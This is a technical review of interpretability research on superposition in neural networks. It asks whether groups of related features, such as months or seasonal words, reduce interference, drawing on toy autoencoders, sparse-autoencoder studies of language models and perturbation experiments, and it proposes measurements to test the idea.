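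*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle from the same kind of statistics for word embeddings, which assign each word a vector based on how often it occurs near other words. If the association between two months depends only on the time between them, every row of the association matrix is a shifted copy of the first, so its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. Apart from a constant component, the slowest pair of waves is typically the strongest. It gives month n the coordinates cos(2πn/12) and sin(2πn/12), which lie on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those that arrange musical chords in the circle of fifths.

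Words other than the months also had overlapping directions. Prieto and colleagues mapped the word directions into two dimensions with UMAP, a method that keeps similar vectors close together. When the network had 200 dimensions, words formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The science cluster had separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers trained the network with weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight size. Two other mapping methods also showed clusters.

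As the layer became wider, frequent groups of words lost their overlap first. The month directions approached right angles while the first ten Roman numerals, which are less frequent, still overlapped in an orderly way. This matches the tendency toward orthogonal directions that Elhage and colleagues observed. Neither set of experiments found that related features keep overlapping when there is enough room to separate them.

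Most of the recoverable words needed the ReLU. Prieto and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in a model with 800 dimensions, and classified the 522 most frequent words as in linear superposition and another 4,073 as in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 words presumably did not reach the threshold with either decoder.

The network therefore represented almost six words per dimension at this tolerance, but the 522 words it represented linearly do not by themselves show that correlations help. A network with 800 dimensions could give each of those words its own dimension and read them all linearly even if they were independent. Comparing how well the network reconstructs the same word with and without its usual context gives stronger evidence that correlations help.

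### Predicting a word from its context

For example, the word "Beatles" had an R² close to zero when it was the only word in the input. On validation texts, "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members reached an R² above 0.5. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the reconstruction was better in context than with the word alone.

Other words behaved similarly. "Christmas" alone had a reconstruction of only 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" and "Day" raised it. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the samples containing "Christmas". For "mbar", the abbreviation for a unit of air pressure, context helped in every sample containing it, with contributions from "barometric" and "inHg" (inches of mercury).

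These contributions help because the context words are evidence that the word is present. A passage that mentions Lennon, McCartney and Liverpool probably mentions the Beatles, and a network can predict this without storing the word "Beatles" accurately. Suppose that 1% of passages are about the band, and "Beatles" appears in 60% of those and 0.1% of the rest. A decoder given only whether a passage is about the band, and returning the corresponding probability, has an R² of 0.51 without any information about the word beyond its context.

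The equation for the tied readout makes it possible to separate the two sources of information:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + context + bᵢ)

Here "context" is the total contribution of all other active words. In any given context, adding the word to the passage raises the word's reconstructed value by at most ‖wᵢ‖². If ‖wᵢ‖² is less than 1, the network cannot output exactly 1 for the word when it is present and exactly 0 when it is absent from an otherwise identical passage.

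The following table shows the consequence for "Christmas", using a squared length of 0.6 and a bias of −0.4. These values are invented, but they give the reported reconstruction of 0.2 for the word alone.

| Context | Contribution of context | "Christmas" present | "Christmas" absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Some seasonal words | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Many seasonal words | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

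The network reconstructs "Christmas" perfectly in a strongly seasonal passage, but returns 0.4 for a similar passage that never mentions it. A more negative bias would reduce this false positive but worsen the reconstruction in every passage that does mention Christmas. In the trained models, the ReLU and the bias suppressed false positives in seasonal contexts, but also weakened the reconstruction of "Christmas" in unusual contexts. The effect was stronger for "mbar", which the network could not reconstruct at all outside its usual context.

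"December" adds its own contribution to the readout of "Christmas", which is useful because December passages often mention Christmas. This is the coherent addition described earlier, but between features that only tend to occur together. It differs from averaging out interference because "December" doesn't cancel any of the interference that "bridge" causes in that readout.

The prediction does involve a kind of averaging. Each seasonal word is weak evidence about the topic, and several together are more reliable than one. But the errors that average out here come from variation in which words a writer happens to use.

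Karkada and colleagues show that other words also contain this evidence. They took English Wikipedia statistics covering 25,000 words, removed all co-occurrences between months, and computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. They left out "May", which is also a verb. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the time of year, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough to recover it.

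Their explanation treats the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words. The corresponding eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while removing the co-occurrences among the twelve months changes only 144 entries of the matrix, so it has little effect on the main components. Two months can therefore have similar directions because they share a context, even if they never occur in the same passage. Such an overlap is not evidence that one month helps to reconstruct the other.

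Context can determine a word's direction even when the network reconstructs the word poorly. Prieto and colleagues separately mapped the words with an R² below 0.3 and found that they still formed meaningful clusters. The network had learned each word's topic without storing enough information to determine whether the word was present. A cluster of related directions therefore doesn't prove that the network represents its members accurately, let alone that their overlap increases the signal-to-interference ratio.

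### Circles without correlated inputs

A circular arrangement can also arise from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and return the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once across the training and validation data, so no two numbers were correlated. The number embeddings still formed circles.

To explain this, the researchers distinguish presence-coding from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a passage contains "December". A value-coding feature is a number that a linear readout can estimate, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle.

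For addition with remainders, the network can represent each number a as an angle of 2πa/113, or a multiple of it. The sum of two numbers then corresponds to the sum of their angles, and the network can compute it from sines and cosines:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Plotting the cosine of each angle against its sine gives a circle. The circle appears because the network uses these two values in its calculation. The network can represent them in orthogonal directions, so the circle requires neither superposition nor constructive interference.

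A second network learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Linear probes trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98. To test whether the networks used their value-coding features, the researchers removed either those features or everything else from the embeddings.

| What remains in the embeddings | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on addition |
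|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding features only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except value-coding features | 22.4% | 3.1% |

More than 90% of the dimensions were thus almost unnecessary for either task.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two explanations apart by checking whether the arrangement of features matches which ones are active together. It does for the months in Wikipedia, but not for the numbers or cities. But months could also have a value-coding component, since a model may use the time of year to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. The researchers leave open whether presence-coding features can have such components, and leave separating the two explanations in real models to future work.

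### Other texts and architectures

Prieto and colleagues repeated the word experiment with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, using samples of ten records each. They again found clusters of related words, and the days of the week formed a circle, so the result does not depend on Wikipedia's style or subject matter.

They also trained a small transformer with two layers, 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words. At each position in a text, it had to predict which words had appeared so far. Related words clustered, and the months formed a circle here too. This extends the result to a network that reads words in order, but the task is still to remember a set of words, whereas a language model has to predict the next word.

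Longer passages made linear superposition more effective. As the researchers combined more records into each sample, more words were active at once, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear probe could reproduce more of the ReLU autoencoder's output. If the features had been independent, having more of them active would only have increased the interference.

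Prieto and colleagues say their setting is intentionally simple and does not capture the full richness of language-model representations. They do not have a complete mathematical account of when constructive interference dominates and when filtering does, and they call studying networks without tied weights an important next step.

Tied weights can make overlap necessary when it otherwise would not be. In the holiday example, a network with separate readout directions could store only Christmas and Easter, at right angles, and read "mentions a holiday" as their sum. It would recover all three features as accurately as the tied network.

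## Feature groups and interference in trained language models

In the toy models, researchers chose the features and could compare every readout with its true value. In a trained language model, they have to estimate the features from neuron responses, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), or how changing the activations affects later layers. Studies using these methods have shown that a phrase can be identified from several neurons together, and that related features often have overlapping directions. None of these studies measured the signal-to-interference ratio for a group of related features.

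### Phrases read from several neurons

Tokens often don't match units of meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, and "Harvard" becomes "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it. Early layers therefore probably combine tokens into words and phrases, and there are far more common phrases than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors" in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The neurons had to fire on the whole compound but not on either of its words when paired with a different word.

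Many neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a larger collection of text they also fired on a wide range of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, it responded to German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those passages would have misunderstood it.

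The three "social security" neurons described earlier come from this experiment. Some unrelated phrases activated one of them more strongly than "social security" did, but the sum of all three still separated "social security" from those phrases. Suppose "social security" gives each neuron an activation of 1, and another phrase gives one neuron an activation of 2 and the others 0. That neuron is more active for the wrong phrase, but the sum is 3 for "social security" and 2 for the other phrase. This is averaging over neurons, because all three carry the same feature and differ only in their interference. If their errors were independent and equally large, using three neurons instead of one would improve the signal-to-interference ratio by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

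Phrases are an unusually easy case because only one phrase of a given length can end at any given token, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases. The network therefore never has to read two features for phrases of the same length at once. The only interference between these features is that one can be confused with another, which is the less harmful kind. Features such as Christmas, December and snow occur together, so the result does not carry over directly to them.

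Summing neurons' activations can also work for a reason unrelated to superposition, which is that each neuron covers different cases. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for several sports, and a probe that sums them can identify athletes, though only one of the neurons responds to any given athlete. Suppose there are five such neurons with independent errors of equal size. If only one carries a signal, summing all five leaves the signal unchanged but multiplies the interference by √5, so the signal-to-interference ratio is about 2.2 times lower than for that neuron alone. If all five carried the same signal, the ratio would be about 2.2 times higher. Summing the readouts of related features therefore reduces interference relative to the signal only when enough of the features are active together.

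The phrase experiment shows that the information is available, but the researchers did the adding themselves, so the probe provides little evidence about whether a later layer does the same. The models' weights provide some indirect support. In an idealised network that stores many phrases in few neurons, the neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found that this combination was much clearer in the early layers of every model. A negative bias lets each neuron remove small interference before a later layer adds the outputs, as in the constructed networks.

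Larger models may also carry some features more redundantly. When the researchers set a single neuron for French text to zero, the prediction loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. Other neurons in the largest model may carry the same feature, or the neuron they removed may have been less important. All of these models come from one family and were trained on the same data.

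### Clusters of related features

The neurons in the phrase experiment all carry one feature, while SAEs provide evidence about how a model arranges many related features. Bricken and colleagues found that the features in their SAEs came in clusters. An SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 4,096 features had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Features with similar meanings had directions separated by small angles, so their overlaps were large and positive.

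The same pattern appeared in a much larger model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco, were near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Anthropic does not disclose the model's size, so we cannot calculate how much two random directions in this layer would overlap.

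Bricken and colleagues suggest that similar directions reflect similar effects on the model's output. For example, a model might have different features for full stops in different kinds of text. All of them should make a space followed by a capital letter more likely, so it is natural for them to produce similar neuron activations. Overlap between such features also does less harm, because if the network mistakes one full-stop feature for another, most of its prediction is still right.

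In the earlier example of telling Christmas from December, a decoder confused the two features in about 13% of cases at an overlap of 0.9. Suppose that each feature's effect on the output is a vector of length 1. Confusing the features then causes a squared error of 2 if their effects are unrelated (inner product 0), but only 0.2 if the inner product is 0.9. In the second case, a 13% confusion rate produces the same average squared error as a 1.3% rate between features with unrelated effects. The toy models of correlated features had no such reduction in error, because they had to return every feature value separately.

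Shared effects can explain positive overlap even between features that exclude each other. Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits, so they should rarely be active on the same token. In the 2022 toy models, features that excluded each other had opposite directions, but the base64 features have similar ones. Features that exclude each other cannot average out interference on a single token, because usually only one of them is active.

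Features with similar directions therefore don't necessarily form a feature group, whose members must tend to be active together. On a coarse scale, SAE features that often occur together do lie closer together than random geometry would predict. But some neighbouring features probably rarely occur in the same text. For example, the neighbourhood of an immunology feature in Claude 3 Sonnet contains a separate cluster for immunity in legal and social contexts. These features share a word with the medical ones, but texts about diplomatic immunity are rarely about vaccines.

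### One split feature or a continuous variable

The number of features in a cluster depends on the SAE as well as on the model. A single "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They conjecture that the model has a fixed set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small SAE merges each cluster into a few broader features, which a larger SAE separates. But an SAE might also split a single feature of the model into several.

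Some of the finer features correspond to real differences in the model's predictions. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest SAE, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical text makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In a larger SAE, a feature for "the" in machine learning text favours "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra favours "quotient" and "subgroup". The third base64 feature responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a meaning the researchers had not expected.

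The learned features are also partly reproducible. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs for two language models that differed only in their random seeds. They matched each feature of one model to the feature of the other with the most similar activations. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. This suggests that the SAEs recover something about the models, but not that they divide each cluster correctly.

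An SAE also divides a topic more finely when the topic's concepts occur more often. Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that an SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency was roughly 1 divided by the number of features still in use. An SAE would therefore need about a billion features in use to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest SAE had features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all.

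Information can be present even when no single feature represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Such a combination uses related features but doesn't average them, because each supplies information that the other lacks.

Splitting would make the benefit of averaging look larger than it is. Suppose an SAE represents one feature of the model by ten learned features with overlaps of 0.95. Their readouts contain almost the same interference, so by the earlier formula the ten are equivalent to only 1.05 independent readouts. Their sum would still be ten times as large as a single readout, which a researcher could mistake for coherent addition when it is the same signal counted ten times.

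A cluster may also consist of samples along a continuous variable. As the variable changes, the activations trace a curve or surface, often called a feature manifold. An SAE can approximate a curve by placing learned features at intervals along it. With twelve features evenly spaced on a circle, each overlaps with its neighbours by 0.87. With 24, the overlap rises to 0.97, although the model hasn't changed. All the readouts use the same two dimensions, so their errors are combinations of only two independent errors, however many features the SAE learns.

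Some learned features may be samples of a continuous variable. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to particular positions in a list, whatever the list contains, and these may be points along a single variable for position. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features for "the" in different contexts, and note that such features might form a two-dimensional family, with the token as one parameter and the context as the other. Neither observation shows that the model uses a continuous variable. Researchers could get better evidence by varying position or context gradually and checking whether the activations move smoothly between the learned directions.

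### How overlaps change with width

Feature vectors should overlap less as models become wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this to explain why larger language models make better predictions. They trained ReLU autoencoders on up to 10,240 independent features, some more frequent than others, and varied the width m. They used a modified form of weight decay to control how many features the models represented. When it pushed every feature vector towards a length of 1, the models represented nearly all features, and the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m. This held for three quite different frequency distributions.

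Widening the layer reduces interference because the mean squared overlap is close to 1/m, as calculated earlier. In the example with 40 active features, a layer four times as wide would reduce the interference from 0.2 to 0.1, the same improvement as averaging four readouts with independent errors.

When the models represented only the most frequent features, the loss followed a power law in the width only if the feature frequencies also followed a power law.

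Liu and colleagues then analysed four families of open language models and report that the models match the toy model with strong superposition. Shi and colleagues give the fitted exponent for the language models' loss as 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the theory's predicted value of 1. This agreement does not by itself show that overlap causes the loss, because wider models usually also have more layers and parameters, which improve predictions in other ways.

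Related features also have little effect on an average over all pairs of features. Suppose the 100,000 features in the example form groups of ten with an overlap of 0.3 inside each group. Each feature's nine related partners add only 0.000008 to its mean squared overlap, compared with 0.001 from the 99,990 unrelated features. But when the whole group is active, those nine partners add 2.7 to the feature's readout, far more than the typical interference of 0.2 from 40 unrelated features. A language model could therefore follow the 1/m rule closely whether or not its related features overlap.

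### Interference between unrelated features

The calculations for averaging assumed that features outside the group have random directions. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found evidence against this assumption in language models. They examined pairs of SAE features that interfere strongly even though they belong to clusters with different meanings. The same patterns of interference recurred across models with different architectures and training. We would not expect different models to share these overlaps if they were accidents of each training run.

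Structured overlap can make averaging much less effective, as in the earlier example of a public-holiday feature that overlaps with all ten members of the Christmas group. But if an outside feature overlaps with only one of the ten members, averaging still reduces the interference to a tenth, even though the overlap is not random.

The effect on a group thus depends on whether its members share interference from features outside the group, which a list of strongly interfering pairs does not show. It also depends on how often the interfering features are active together. A large overlap between two features may survive training because they hardly ever occur on the same input. Gong and colleagues attribute the shared patterns to stable semantic associations that people do not fully understand. If so, some of the "unrelated" features may be related in the training data, and some of their interference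 may be useful.

Bricken and colleagues had found a different pattern in how features affect the predicted tokens. Their two small models each had a feature for Arabic script. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features raised the scores of tokens in Arabic script, but their many small effects on other tokens looked almost like random noise. For a feature for a journal abbreviation in citations, the activations had a correlation of 0.98, but the effects on the scores had a negative correlation, because the full stop after the abbreviation was the only token the feature strongly affected in both models.

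Both results can be true, because Bricken and colleagues compared effects on output tokens in single-layer models, whereas Gong and colleagues compared interference between features in larger language models. Many of the small effects also concern tokens that are already very unlikely, so controlling them would barely reduce the training loss. Interference between features that later layers use could matter more and be more consistent.

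### A test of error correction

A network can tolerate some interference if later layers remove it. The constructed networks did this by rounding, which removes small errors but preserves the values of active features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether language models do something similar. If they do, later layers should respond more strongly to a change along a feature direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of feature directions.

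The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. At an early layer, the researchers took the activation vector at the last token of each of 30 short texts and rotated it towards a chosen direction, keeping its length the same. They then measured how much this changed the activations at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern called an activation plateau. The researchers increased the angle and recorded where the response rose past a threshold.

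The researchers needed directions that were likely to be features, so for most of the analysis they used contrastive directions, which are average differences between the activations for matched texts. The direction for gender, for example, comes from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 directions covered 14 concepts such as wealth and tense, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The researchers tested the directions in pairs, first each one separately and then mixtures of the two in different proportions.

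Let x and y be the parts of the change along the two directions when the response reaches the threshold, and let x₀ and y₀ be the amounts needed along each direction alone. The researchers fitted the curve

(x/x₀)ᵖ + (y/y₀)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters once each direction has been scaled by its own sensitivity, so an even mixture of two directions breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to be larger too. In the limit of very large p, each direction has its own independent threshold, and an even mixture must be √2 times as large as a change along one direction. The model still responds to inputs with two active features, because each feature reaches its threshold if both are active at full strength.

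| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Found by searching for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Average differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The likely feature directions all had a mean p above 2, while the controls were close to 2. The differences between random texts are the most informative control, because they have the same overall statistics as contrastive directions but no shared concept. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.0. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other language models, at other layers and with other ways of measuring the response. The evidence is weaker for directions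 found by searching for a large effect, because their confidence interval almost reaches 2.

### Why the exponent must exceed 2

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim connect p with superposition by assuming that the response depends on a sum over all features. Each feature contributes the size of the change along its direction, raised to the power p and multiplied by a weight for its sensitivity. With p = 2, this sum cannot favour the many feature directions that superposition requires. If d features have equal weights and are spread as evenly as possible over m dimensions, the sum is d/m for every change of length 1, whether or not the change points along a feature. Unequal weights make some directions more sensitive than others, but mixtures of the most sensitive features then produce a larger response than the least sensitive features do.

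A higher power increases the contribution of one large projection relative to many small ones. The table below applies the same formula to the example with 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, using random directions and equal weights. A change of length 1 along one feature's direction contributes 1 through that feature, and the table compares this with the total contribution from all the other features.

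| p | Extra size needed for an even mixture of two features | Contribution of all other features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 100 |
| 2.3 | 5% | 40 |
| 3 | 12% | 5 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.3 |

The middle column describes two features on their own, where the measured effect is small. At the median value for contrastive directions, p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. If all 100,000 features had this exponent, the response to a feature would hardly differ from the response to a random direction, since 40 of the 41 units would come from other features.

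However, the true exponent could be higher. The fit assumes that other features contribute very little, but in this example they would contribute about the same amount for every mixture of the two directions, which would pull the fitted p towards 2. If the exponent were 3.4 for all features, the fitted value would be about 2.3.

Inaccurate feature directions have the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied their test to a small denoising network whose features are known. The network has four to sixteen times as many features as neurons. The true feature directions gave values of p between 3 and 3.4. Directions that overlapped the true ones by about 0.8 gave values between 2.3 and 2.6, close to those for language models. They put little weight on the exact numbers because the small network differs from a language model in many ways.

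The plateaus may also arise because real activations lie near a curved surface and later layers push slightly displaced activations back towards it, without correcting individual features. A high exponent p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, the researchers searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Single features or groups

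The error-correction experiment tested pairs of single directions. Before testing a pair, the researchers removed the part of one direction that lay along the other. If the overlap was large, the remainder might no longer represent the original concept, so they kept only the 318 of 528 pairs with an overlap below 0.1. The excluded pairs included pairs of natural languages, which are among the most closely related directions in the set.

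The overlap between those languages may come partly from how the researchers constructed the language directions. Each direction is a language's average activation vector minus the average for the same English texts, so any two directions share the English part. Even if the average vectors for English, French and Spanish were orthogonal and equally long, the French and Spanish directions would have an overlap of 0.5.

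The same test could in principle distinguish averaging from separate error correction. If a later layer used only the average of the Christmas and snow readouts, its response would depend on x + y, so p would be 1. An even mixture of the two directions would then break the plateau at 71% of the size needed for either direction alone. A model could also do both, correcting each feature separately in one layer and averaging over the group in a later one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not compare related with unrelated pairs in this way, or measure whether one active member of a group makes the readout of another more accurate.

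## What a measurement would have to show

The idea that related features average out interference combines four claims:

- Active group members raise one another's readouts.
- The errors in their readouts are independent enough for averaging to reduce them.
- The group has a higher signal-to-interference ratio than a single feature whose vector has the same length.
- Later layers of the network use the improvement.

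Each claim can fail while others hold. Ten orthogonal members have independent errors but don't change one another's readouts, while ten parallel members change one another's readouts but don't have independent errors. In the simple model of ten features, a moderate overlap produces both effects, but shrinking the group's vector to the length of a single feature's vector removes the whole gain. Later layers may also not use a higher ratio, and the experiment with the three "social security" neurons did not rule this out.

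### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure of superposition that does not require knowing a network's true features. They train an SAE on a layer and add up each learned feature's activations over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all learned features gives each one a share pᵢ. The number of effective features F and the degree of superposition are then

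H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,  F = eᴴ,  superposition = F/N

where H is the Shannon entropy of the shares and N is the number of neurons. Ten features with equal shares give F = 10. Three features with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ give F = 2.8, because the less active ones count for less. The layer is in superposition if F exceeds N.

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This isn't literally true of linear readouts, because the three features in the example still need three orthogonal directions. The researchers themselves recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as an absolute count.

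The measure was validated on 100 ReLU autoencoders with 20 features and five dimensions, trained at many levels of sparsity. Superposition calculated from SAE activations alone had a correlation of 0.94 with superposition calculated from the weights, a method that requires known features. The toy features were independent, so this result is little evidence that the measure works for related ones.

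In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 learned features were active at least occasionally, but F was only 5,600. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to half in small networks. The researchers suggest that dropout forces a network to store each feature on several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, this redundancy lowers F, but F does not measure whether the errors of those neurons cancel.

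Bereska and colleagues also tested a prediction about adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that such changes exploit interference, so adversarial training should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, the effect depended on the task and the size of the network. F as much as doubled with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. Wide networks tended to gain effective features and narrow ones to lose them. The researchers interpret this to mean that a network adds features that help it resist the changes if it has spare capacity, and drops features if it doesn't.

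*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* found that adversarial training only reduced superposition in ReLU autoencoders with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When 70 features had small values and 30 had large ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 small ones. This fits the pattern for networks without spare capacity, but the paper covers only sparsity levels at which adversarial training consistently removed more features.

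That paper measures superposition by dividing the total squared length of the feature directions by the number of dimensions. This measure can be misleading for related features. For example, the linear solution for 10,000 words in 200 dimensions has a total squared length of 200, so the measure is 1. It would also be 1 for 200 orthogonal features, although here all 10,000 words share the space.

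F depends only on each learned feature's total activation. The formula contains neither the feature directions nor any information about which features are active together. Suppose an SAE finds ten features exactly, and each has the same share. F is 10 in all of the following cases, but the average of the ten readouts has very different signal-to-interference ratios, assuming 40 outside features in 1,000 dimensions:

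| Directions | Active features | F | Ratio for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | One at a time | 10 | 1.6 |
| Orthogonal | All together | 10 | 15.8 |
| Parallel | All together | 10 | 50 |

### Overlaps and reconstruction in context

Pairwise overlaps show how much one active feature adds to another's readout, but not whether the addition is correct. That depends on how often the two features are active together.

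Overlaps within a group also do not determine how strongly the members' errors are correlated. The correlation equals the overlap if outside features have random directions. But suppose ten orthogonal members share the layer with the feature "mentions a public holiday", which points in their mean direction and is active on half of the texts. It adds a variance of 0.025 to each readout, compared with 0.04 from the 40 random features. The errors of any two members correlate at 0.38, although their directions do not overlap. Averaging the ten readouts reduces the error by one third instead of two thirds.

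Shi and colleagues define superposition benefit as the reconstruction error of the best orthogonal arrangement of the same width minus the error of the arrangement under study, using the best decoder of a given kind for each. This benefit can be positive even when the features are independent. For the two independent features with directions +1 and −1, each active on 1% of inputs, it is about 0.0097 if any decoder is allowed, which is 98% of the error from dropping one feature. To isolate the effect of related features, a researcher would have to compare the benefit with and without their co-activation.

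Comparing how well a feature is reconstructed alone and in context comes closer to answering the question. Prieto and colleagues did this for words such as "Beatles", but context can improve reconstruction by making a word predictable, without reducing interference. The network was also trained on long passages, so its biases suit inputs with many active words. Part of the improvement in context may only offset a bias that is too negative for a word on its own.

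### An experiment with known features

A researcher who knows the features can calculate the error of every readout exactly. The experiment could start from the earlier example, with 1,000 dimensions, random directions for unrelated features, and groups whose members have a chosen overlap. The researcher could then vary the group size K, the overlap c and the number of other active features L. For each input, the error of a readout is its value minus everything the group's own active members contribute.

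If the earlier calculation is right, the errors of two members have a correlation of c, and quadrupling L doubles the size of each error. The error of the average, as a fraction of the error of one readout, should be √(c + (1 − c)/K). It falls as 1/√K for orthogonal members and levels off at √c for overlapping ones:

| Group size K | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
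| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

A weak correlation is hard to detect in a small group. With four members, an overlap of 0.1 changes the expected value only from 0.50 to 0.57. A thousand independent inputs are enough to measure this difference, because they determine a standard deviation to within about 2%. If the samples overlap, like the Wikipedia passages described earlier, the measurement would need more of them.

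If the researcher chooses the directions, the experiment only checks the arithmetic. The next step is to train a network on the same groups of features and measure the directions it learns. At a fixed vector length, if the directions of features outside the group are random, the best linear readout of the group has a ratio of 5, the same as for a single feature. A trained network could exceed this by arranging unrelated features so that they overlap little with the group's mean direction. If the interference along that direction had half its usual variance, the ratio would be 7.1. Such a result would support the claim of a higher ratio at the same length.

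The number of active topics must also stay fixed. As in the earlier calculation, fewer active topics with vectors of the same length cause less interference, which raises the ratio even if the group under study hasn't improved.

Models trained to predict board-game moves offer an intermediate step before language models, because the researcher knows the position on the board while training determines the feature directions. Shi and colleagues report that in a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), linear probes reconstructed chess positions from a model's activations with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.85 for the best SAEs. Labelled board properties can therefore provide a more reliable reference than SAE features alone.

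### The same experiment in a language model

Researchers can use an SAE to find candidate groups in a language model, but they should decide from the text itself whether each property is present. They would use half of the texts to choose the groups and estimate readout directions, and the other half to measure errors. Using the same estimates for selection and evaluation can give the wrong result a high score. Shi and colleagues describe a check of a common SAE score that uses the same probes to choose learned features and to judge the effect of removing them. The check included an artificial SAE that returned the exact values of 4,096 true features, and it scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs.

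The researcher can estimate the errors from texts that contain the same group members but differ in other respects. A readout's error on a text is the difference between its value there and its mean over all these texts. This works only if the members are equally strong in every text. If some texts are more about Christmas than others, all ten readouts rise and fall together. For orthogonal members, variation in strength with a standard deviation of 0.2 would produce an error correlation of 0.5 if interference from outside the group had the same standard deviation. To keep the strength steady, the researcher could combine one fixed passage about Christmas with many unrelated passages, although the surrounding text may still change how strongly the model represents Christmas.

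A researcher can change the group size by choosing texts that mention different numbers of seasonal properties, or by adding and removing feature vectors directly. The direct method changes the group without changing other properties of the text, but it may produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

Removing members also tests whether later layers use the group. The researcher subtracts one member's contribution from the activations, then several members' contributions, and measures how later readouts and the predicted next words change. If a later layer uses the average of ten orthogonal members, removing one lowers its signal from 1 to 0.9 and the ratio from 15.8 to 14.2. Removing a different member should have the same effect. However, the predicted words could also change because the model uses each feature separately.

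Adding vectors of equal length in different directions distinguishes these possibilities. A vector of length 1 along the mean direction raises the average of the ten readouts by 0.32, one along a single member's direction raises it by 0.10, and one along the difference between two members leaves it unchanged. A later layer that uses the average should respond most to the first vector, less to the second and least to the third. A layer that applies a separate threshold to each feature should instead respond most easily to a change along one member's direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's perturbation study provides a suitable method.

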